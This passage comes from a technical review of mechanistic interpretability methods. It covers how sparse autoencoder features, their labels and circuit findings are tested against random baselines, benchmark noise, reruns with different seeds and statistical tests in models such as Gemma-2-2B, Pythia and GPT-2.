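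Birardi and Paulo tested groups of features on a larger scale, in Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT. Their program runs each feature on a few short related prompts and applies fixed rules to decide whether it stands for a word, a concept, a relationship or an output such as "say Austin". It then groups features with the same role and name. To test the groups, they inhibited the groups for one item and amplified the groups for another, for example to make the model name California's capital instead of Texas's. They ran 44,596 such interventions and compared the results with interventions on random features from the same layers and on the most influential features in the graph.

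| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to state capital | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Character to author | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Product to company founder | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painting to painter's first name | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups clearly did better than the controls, and the model's attention was free to change, so the method did not guarantee these effects. But the percentages are generous, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried different combinations of groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. Some combinations also amplified features for the answer itself. Making the model say "Sacramento" in this way shows that the label "Sacramento" is right, but not that the model usually uses California to reach that answer.

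### Language models as annotators

Labelling and grouping the nodes of one graph takes a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have the language model GPT-5 mini do it for 5 to 60 cents. The model writes a description of each feature, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes.

The automatic groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and had to choose which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model was right 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, 66.6% for the human groups and 22.1% for random groups. In a second test, it had to pick out texts that activate the supernode's features. It scored 81.7% for the automatic groups, 81.8% for the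 human ones and 54.7% for random groups. The first test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same kind of feature descriptions. Neither test shows that a group plays the role its name suggests.

Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. The program found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two others, a person found suitable features that the program had missed, and in one there were none. The program was given the question and the model's most likely answers, which were enough to predict an intermediate place such as "Texas". The study did not include questions for which the model is known to skip the intermediate step, so it cannot show how often the program would report that step by mistake. The interventions are better evidence, because setting these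 supernodes to zero made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, including on questions that the model originally got wrong.

On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. Human labels can be too coarse as well. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" after looking at ordinary texts. Only when they plotted its activity on all two-digit additions did they realise that it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". In few other subjects can researchers check a label so completely.

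Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A language model selected ten for human review, and two seemed interesting. In one, Gemma completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contains features for rivers although the text mentions no water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They take this as a sign of planning. But roads often follow rivers, so the phrase "the highway begins to follow" might have activated the river features without any planning.

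## Tests of features and their labels against random baselines

Someone who sees a node labelled "rivers" in an attribution graph assumes that the feature is a real unit of the network and that "rivers" describes it. Researchers can't check these assumptions by hand for millions of features, so they use scores that summarise a whole sparse autoencoder (SAE). A high score is evidence of good features only if an SAE with bad features would score lower. To test whether it would, researchers have compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some part is random.

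### Four common scores

Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds activations. If x is an activation, x̂ the reconstruction and E an average over many activations, the score is

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average activation.

Automatic label scoring uses two language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label. The other receives the label and 100 texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

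Sparse probing tests whether one or a few features can detect a known concept such as sentiment. The researcher picks the features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a probe on them and reports its accuracy.

Causal editing tests whether features can be used to change one fact in a model's output without changing others. In the RAVEL test, the researcher takes some of the features active on "Paris", chosen by a learned mask, and replaces their values with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language its people speak. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect would score 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall.

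### What a good label has to get right

Suppose a feature has the label "chess". There are three separate questions about it:

- Is the feature active only on texts about chess?
- Is it active on all texts about chess? The share on which it is active is its sensitivity.
- Does changing it affect what the model writes about chess?

The usual label score mostly measures whether a feature is active only on texts that fit its label. If 20 of 1,000 texts are about chess, and a feature is active on 10 of those 20 and on nothing else, its sensitivity is 50%. In the label test, all 50 active texts are about chess, and only about 1% of the inactive ones are (10 out of 990). A model that follows the label will therefore be right about 99.5% of the time, even though the feature misses half of the chess texts. The test also doesn't change the feature, so it can't show what effects the feature has.

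### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study probes have used random baselines for years. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang found evidence that probes can succeed by memorising. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels as on the real ones. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity. On parts of speech, simple linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy.

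The gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones can be small. A probe tested in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 94.28% of the real tags right, but this is much less impressive given that it also got 74.48% of random tags right.

But two papers also criticise the baseline. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the random task is too unlike real language, because it makes a word such as "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Activations that clearly identify each word also make the tags easier to memorise, so low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful.

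A baseline is most useful if it removes only the information in question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so they must have detected something besides position. On average, their probability of ranking a success above a failure was 0.284 higher than the control's for one model and 0.263 higher for another.

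### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs by randomising the underlying network. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they kept the trained network but replaced each input word with fresh noise every time it appeared. They trained SAEs on every version and scored the labels of 100 features from each SAE.

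In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained and random networks' scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

The labels may still be correct. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a feature can be active only on the word "river" and be correctly labeled "river". Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE might be accurately describing the simple things a random network does. But we can't conclude from a high label score that the network learned the concept in training.

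Heap and colleagues found that another measure, entropy, did separate trained networks from random ones. Entropy here measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words. A feature active on a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts, but tended to stay low in random networks. This suggests that the SAEs found something different in trained networks that the label score did not capture. However, entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

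### Known features that the SAEs missed

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active per activation, so their settings matched the data.

They compared four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can have more active features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold, and Matryoshka arranges features in nested groups.

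When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on fewer than one in 100,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features. Rare features are the most likely to be missed,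 including any that represent dangerous concepts.

These artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark with correlated features and found the same pattern, with TopK ahead. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one, so its success may depend on the artificial data.

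### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions in which some weights were random. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder determines the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

- Frozen Decoder keeps the directions at their random starting values and trains the encoder.
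- Soft-Frozen Decoder trains both parts, but each direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- Frozen Encoder keeps the patterns that activate the features random, and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives average results over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
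|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs on label scores (0.87, or 0.88 in the detailed results, against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The label and editing results come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline and the probing result from the Frozen Decoder baseline, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure.

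The baselines also learned a good deal. A feature's label score depends on when the feature is active, which is determined by the encoder. Both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, so their good label scores are not surprising. Frozen Encoder is a stricter baseline for labels. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so in this comparison label scores did distinguish learned features from mostly random ones.

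Soft-frozen directions can still change substantially during training. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows it to turn by up to about 37 degrees. The part that can change has a length of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so training can give a feature a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is extremely unlikely to have a similarity of at least 0.8 with any given true feature, and conclude that the soft-frozen SAE can't have aligned with meaningful features. But the calculation covers only the starting directions, so it doesn't rule out substantial learning afterwards.

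With a stricter required similarity of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a perpendicular direction, the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. Partial learning of the directions probably doesn't explain the whole result, though the encoder was still free to learn.

The editing scores from other networks add little evidence. All versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and between 0.48 and 0.53 in Llama-3-8B, about what an edit with no effect would score. One Llama baseline had collapsed, explaining none of the variance and performing at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAEs seem to have had little success at editing there.

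Across the two models, trained SAEs beat the random baselines by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training an SAE therefore achieves something, but a probing accuracy of 0.72 is weak evidence of real features when random directions reach 0.69.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers use small differences in SAEs' benchmark scores to choose better designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the scores in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE benchmarks. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

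| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.03 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and frozen SAEs would be too small to trust in a single run of the five-dataset probing test, but large enough in the label test. These thresholds account only for noise in the tests themselves, and retraining an SAE adds more noise.

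The two scores at the bottom of the table have worse problems. For spurious correlation removal, the researcher trains a probe on deliberately biased data, such as data where all the doctors are men, then ablates the features for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether ablating features for one category damages the probe for that category more than the probes for others. With 500 ablated features, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse.

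Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and added a perfect one that contained the true features. With the standard setting of 10 features, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and targeted probe perturbation scores barely correlated with how closely an SAE matched the true directions. Sparse probing scores did, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 in most settings. But sparse probing left no room for improvement on easy tasks. With 16 features, nearly every SAE detected single concepts with more than 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Label scores and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

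Most of the benchmark's measures also failed to distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could separate differences between the variants from chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training. An improvement reported from one run per design could therefore be due to chance. Chanin considers the probing test with 113 datasets the most reliable of those he examined, although it also had difficulty distinguishing variants of the same design.

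### Features that miss their concept

A safety researcher who finds a "harmful requests" feature will want to know whether it is active on all harmful requests. The texts that activate it can't show which harmful requests it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked for 10 similar ones. They didn't show the model the feature's label, because a bad label could have led to unsuitable texts. A feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it.

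They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with a million features and kept the 2,061 that were common enough to study and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples. Most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on at most a fifth. The true shares may be higher, because the selection removed rare features and probably favoured simple ones.

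A low figure could also mean that the new texts were poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people a mix of texts that had failed to activate a well-labelled feature, texts that had activated it, and unrelated texts. People rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. The features had evidently failed to activate on texts that people would group with those examples.

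Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stops responding to text that a more specific feature such as "algebra" covers.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another cause in TopK SAEs. They measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. Suppose an SAE allows two active features, and three features have scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 1.1. If a paraphrase changes the last two scores to 1.1 and 1.2, the third feature replaces the second, even though the scores have hardly changed. Among the features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

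The effect was strongest for rare features in GPT-2, defined as those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. When the number of features allowed to be active rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing an SAE by explained variance would have led to one with less dependable rare features. The total number of features in the SAE made little difference in these experiments. Huang and colleagues raised rare-feature sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points with a training method that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased.

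Some of these dropouts may be correct, because a feature for a particular word or sentence structure should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that word or structure. The drop in sensitivity between settings is therefore more informative than the 0.497 figure.

### From the label to the effect

Even a feature that is active on exactly the right texts may not do what its label suggests. Researchers often search for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then steer or ablate the best candidates. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose two internal values are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first value predicts the output perfectly, but changing that value alone does not affect the output. Ordinary text cannot reveal this, because the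 two values never differ on it.

Guo and colleagues give a real example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that their search method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

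In a broader test on four models, Guo and colleagues compared predictions based on correlation with predictions based on the gradient for each ablation that had some effect. The gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the correlation. The correlation scored below 50% partly because the probe read only the last token of the prompt, where many of the selected features were never active, and the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. A better probe would narrow the gap, but even probes that averaged over the whole prompt overstated the effects. The gradient predictions became unreliable for most features when the researchers steered at five times the feature's maximum normal activity.

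Comparisons between edits also depend on their strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, patched the same group of grammar features in Llama, using two ways of calculating how active each feature was. Edits using the standard calculation switched the model's answer, for example from "is" to "are", on 175 of 304 inputs. When they scaled the alternative edits to the same overall size, 11 of these switches disappeared and one new one appeared. When they scaled them to have the same overall effect on the model's predictions, the two methods agreed on every input. Two SAEs may therefore get different editing scores only because the edits differed in strength.

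Labels based on effects work better for some features. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights to calculate which output words each feature promotes. They selected features whose top ten words were closely related, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "cold", and ablated 100 of these per layer in two models. In 88–100% of cases, this changed the score of the feature's top word more than ablating a control feature of equal size did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. But only about a quarter of Gemma's features met the criteria for related words, and this share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. Many of the others may do something that a list of words can't describe, such as directing attention.

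### Bad scores or bad features?

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. This is reasonable for the results on real activations, because if random and trained SAEs get the same score, a high score is no evidence either way about whether the features are real.

Some direct evidence supports the features. Heap and colleagues cite work on networks trained on chess games, where researchers can check features against the exact board position. SAEs found much more of the board's structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because individual words are already rare and meaningful, so even a random network passes on something that looks like a concept. Liu and Deng's ablations also show that some features have specific effects that controls of the same size lack.

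The defence doesn't apply to the artificial data, where Korznikov and colleagues compared the learned features directly with the true ones and found most of the true ones missing. The severity of the problem depends on the set-up, since Chanin's SAEs matched the true directions fairly well on different artificial data. His SAEs had far fewer features than the data did, and his measure did not penalise them for leaving out the features they had no room for.

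A fairer test on language models would use a score that tracks known features and has little noise. Chanin's results make the 113-dataset probing test a good candidate. If fully trained SAEs clearly beat all three of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines on it, that would suggest the earlier near-ties were due to flawed scores. Otherwise, it would be hard to keep attributing the near-ties to the scores.

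Probing doesn't use labels, so testing them takes a separate experiment. Researchers could label features from trained and frozen SAEs, predict from each label alone what ablating the feature will change, and then ablate the features at equal strength. If the predictions were no more accurate for the trained SAEs, their labels would be no better a guide to how the network works than labels for the partly random features of frozen SAEs. Researchers could also train the SAE again and check whether the same features appear.

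## Repeated analyses and statistical tests

A researcher can repeat an analysis by training an SAE again, searching for a circuit with different prompts, or changing a setting for which there is no strong reason to prefer one value. If the resulting maps differ a lot, a conclusion based on the details of one map may be an accident of that run.

### Measuring the overlap between circuits

Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, they contain 140 different connections in total, so the index is 60/140, or 0.43. This is lower than 60% because the unshared connections of both circuits count. The overlap is still far above chance, since two random circuits of this size in a network with 30,000 connections would share 100 × 100 / 30,000 connections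 on average, or about a third of one connection.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this overlap in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. A typical search method scores every connection on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the connections with the highest averages, and each of these steps can make the result vary.

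They first measured the effects of connections exactly, by patching them one at a time in GPT-2 small. A connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt, often with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The averages can be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. The cutoff is a bigger problem, because even a small error can change which connections are included in the circuit. If two connections have true averages of 1.00 and 0.98 and only one more can be included, a 5% error is enough to select the wrong one.

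Méloux and colleagues next ran an EAP-IG search on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset. A bootstrap sample has as many prompts as the original dataset, drawn from it at random with repeats allowed, so it leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same kind. The third column of the table converts the average index into the share of connections that two circuits of equal size would have in common.

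| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Equivalent share in common | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 72% | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 89% | 15% |

The figures are averages over models and tasks, though the researchers did not paraphrase the verb prompts. A bootstrap should approximate the variation between fresh datasets of the same size, so the gap between the first two rows is surprising. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to a change of prompts than to sampling noise, but a new dataset also introduces sampling noise. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2.

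Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found 28 connections. Another version, which used patching instead of averages and took the median score across prompts instead of the sum, found 10. The two versions shared three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). On the indirect-object task, two search methods found circuits of six and nine connections, with only one in common.

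### What a disagreement between circuits shows

The two Greater-Than circuits gave a different answer from the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so by this measure neither is clearly better. The indirect-object circuits are less informative because the answers of all of them differed from the model's answer on at least 69% of prompts, and differences between poor circuits don't show that there is more than one good circuit.

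Two different circuits can both be adequate. For example, if the network has an OR gate, each circuit may contain a different pathway through it, in which case the disagreement reflects redundancy in the network. Two circuits can also differ because the researchers used different kinds of ablation and so tested slightly different claims.

Instability therefore counts against claims that a circuit is unique or that a particular borderline connection belongs in it. It doesn't refute the claim that a circuit is sufficient, which researchers can test directly on new prompts. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where several explanations would remain even with unlimited data. Some of the instability they measured may be noise that more prompts or better approximations would remove.

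They recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average can hide a stable core surrounded by connections that appear in only some samples. Reporting how often each connection appears would reveal that core.

### Sparse autoencoders with different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the features of two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold allows angles of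 up to about 46 degrees, but unrelated directions in spaces with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The overlap was smaller for wider SAEs and increased with longer training. In a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

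Shared features had better label scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, although the feature's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who searched only the second SAE could have missed this feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared different designs:

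| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

In the main experiment, which used TopK with 64 active features, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than the agreement Paulo and Belrose found, but this experiment used a looser matching rule and smaller SAEs. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

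The unstable features mattered less to the network's output. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. The labels of unstable features also described fragments of text more often, with 38.9% containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many labels still scored well, as Heap and colleagues had found, but the stable share was much smaller than in the trained network across a wide range of similarity thresholds, so reappearance distinguished the two networks.

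A feature can reappear with every random seed and still be wrong. In the earlier example with two concepts, every seed could produce the same misleading "A and B together" feature.

### Reproducible subspaces

Two SAEs may share no features because the axes of one are rotated relative to the other's within the same plane, as in the two-concept example. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features described other SAEs' unstable features almost as well as they described its own.

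They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the shared subspace is large. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, or 59–65% of the full space. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain about 59% of the squared length of a random direction. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises from a different choice of directions within a shared subspace. If many do, a claim that a subspace carries certain information may be reproducible across seeds even when a claim about a single feature is not.

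### Similar scores with different features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference SAEs. Label scores did not consistently improve with more data, and were sometimes higher with less.

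The features were much less similar. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B shared only 2.2% of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. One moderately similar pair of features had the labels "words related to medical topics" and "mathematical expressions, code snippets". An SAE can therefore match another's benchmark scores without containing the same concepts.

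A second reference SAE with a different seed would have shown how much agreement to expect from 500 million tokens alone. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

They also prove that, with enough data, training on a fixed fraction of it leads to the same features as training on all of it. The proof assumes that only one set of features is optimal and that training finds it, and more data can't guarantee either condition.

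### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A repeated search shows how much a circuit varies, while a hypothesis test checks one circuit against a stated standard. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The tests allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
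- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit, which they assume are irrelevant, and remove connections from those.

The tests covered two compiled networks with known circuits and four published circuits. The published ones include the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

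| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear violation. With few prompts, even a bad circuit could pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. A circuit can fail the equivalence test over a difference that is minor in practice, because it fails if it is very slightly worse than the model on every prompt.

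About half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed without making it less faithful. The full and reduced circuits would have a Jaccard index of about 0.5, so two quite different circuits can be equally faithful. In the indirect-object circuit, about a fifth of the connections were removable.

Shi and colleagues also offer more lenient tests against random circuits. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Their faithfulness is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, even though both circuits failed all three strict tests.

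### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) build the repetition into the search. Their program runs an existing search method on 1,000 random subsets of the data and counts how often each component appears in the resulting circuits. In the standard version for image models, each subset leaves out each example with a probability of 60%. The program includes a component if it can establish with 99.9% confidence that the component would appear in more than 95% of such circuits. It excludes a component that would be absent from more than 95%, and drops the rest as undecided.

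The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example. If p is the probability of leaving out an example and τ the required share of votes, then

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. If someone replaces one example, 60% of the random subsets leave out the replacement and give the same results as before, so only the results from the other 40% can change. A component that appeared in 96% of circuits will therefore still appear in at least 56%.

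Anani and colleagues say their guarantee means that the decision on a component stays the same. The formula seems to support a weaker claim, because 56% is a majority but is below the 95% threshold. Rerunning the whole procedure on the edited data could make the component undecided, or bring a previously undecided component into the circuit.

One edit is a small change compared with a bootstrap sample, which leaves out more than a third of the data. Leaving out 99% of the examples each time would raise r to 59, but the original dataset would then have to be large enough for the search to work on 1% of it.

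The certified circuits were often smaller than ordinary ones. When identifying indirect objects in GPT-2, they matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 13% of the network's connections instead of 30%. The accuracy results for images are harder to interpret. Each circuit was for one class, such as crocodiles, and the researchers tested it only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. On one set of difficult images, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that does so much better than the network does not faithfully describe how the network handles those images.

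### Confidence intervals for intervention scores

Suppose a researcher runs 100 interchange interventions and the network gives the predicted output in 90 of them. If p = 0.9 is the observed share, n = 100 the number of tests and z = 1.96 the value for 95% confidence, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.9192 ± 0.0619) / 1.0384,

or about 83% to 94%. With 900 successes in 1,000 tests, the interval would be about 88% to 92%.

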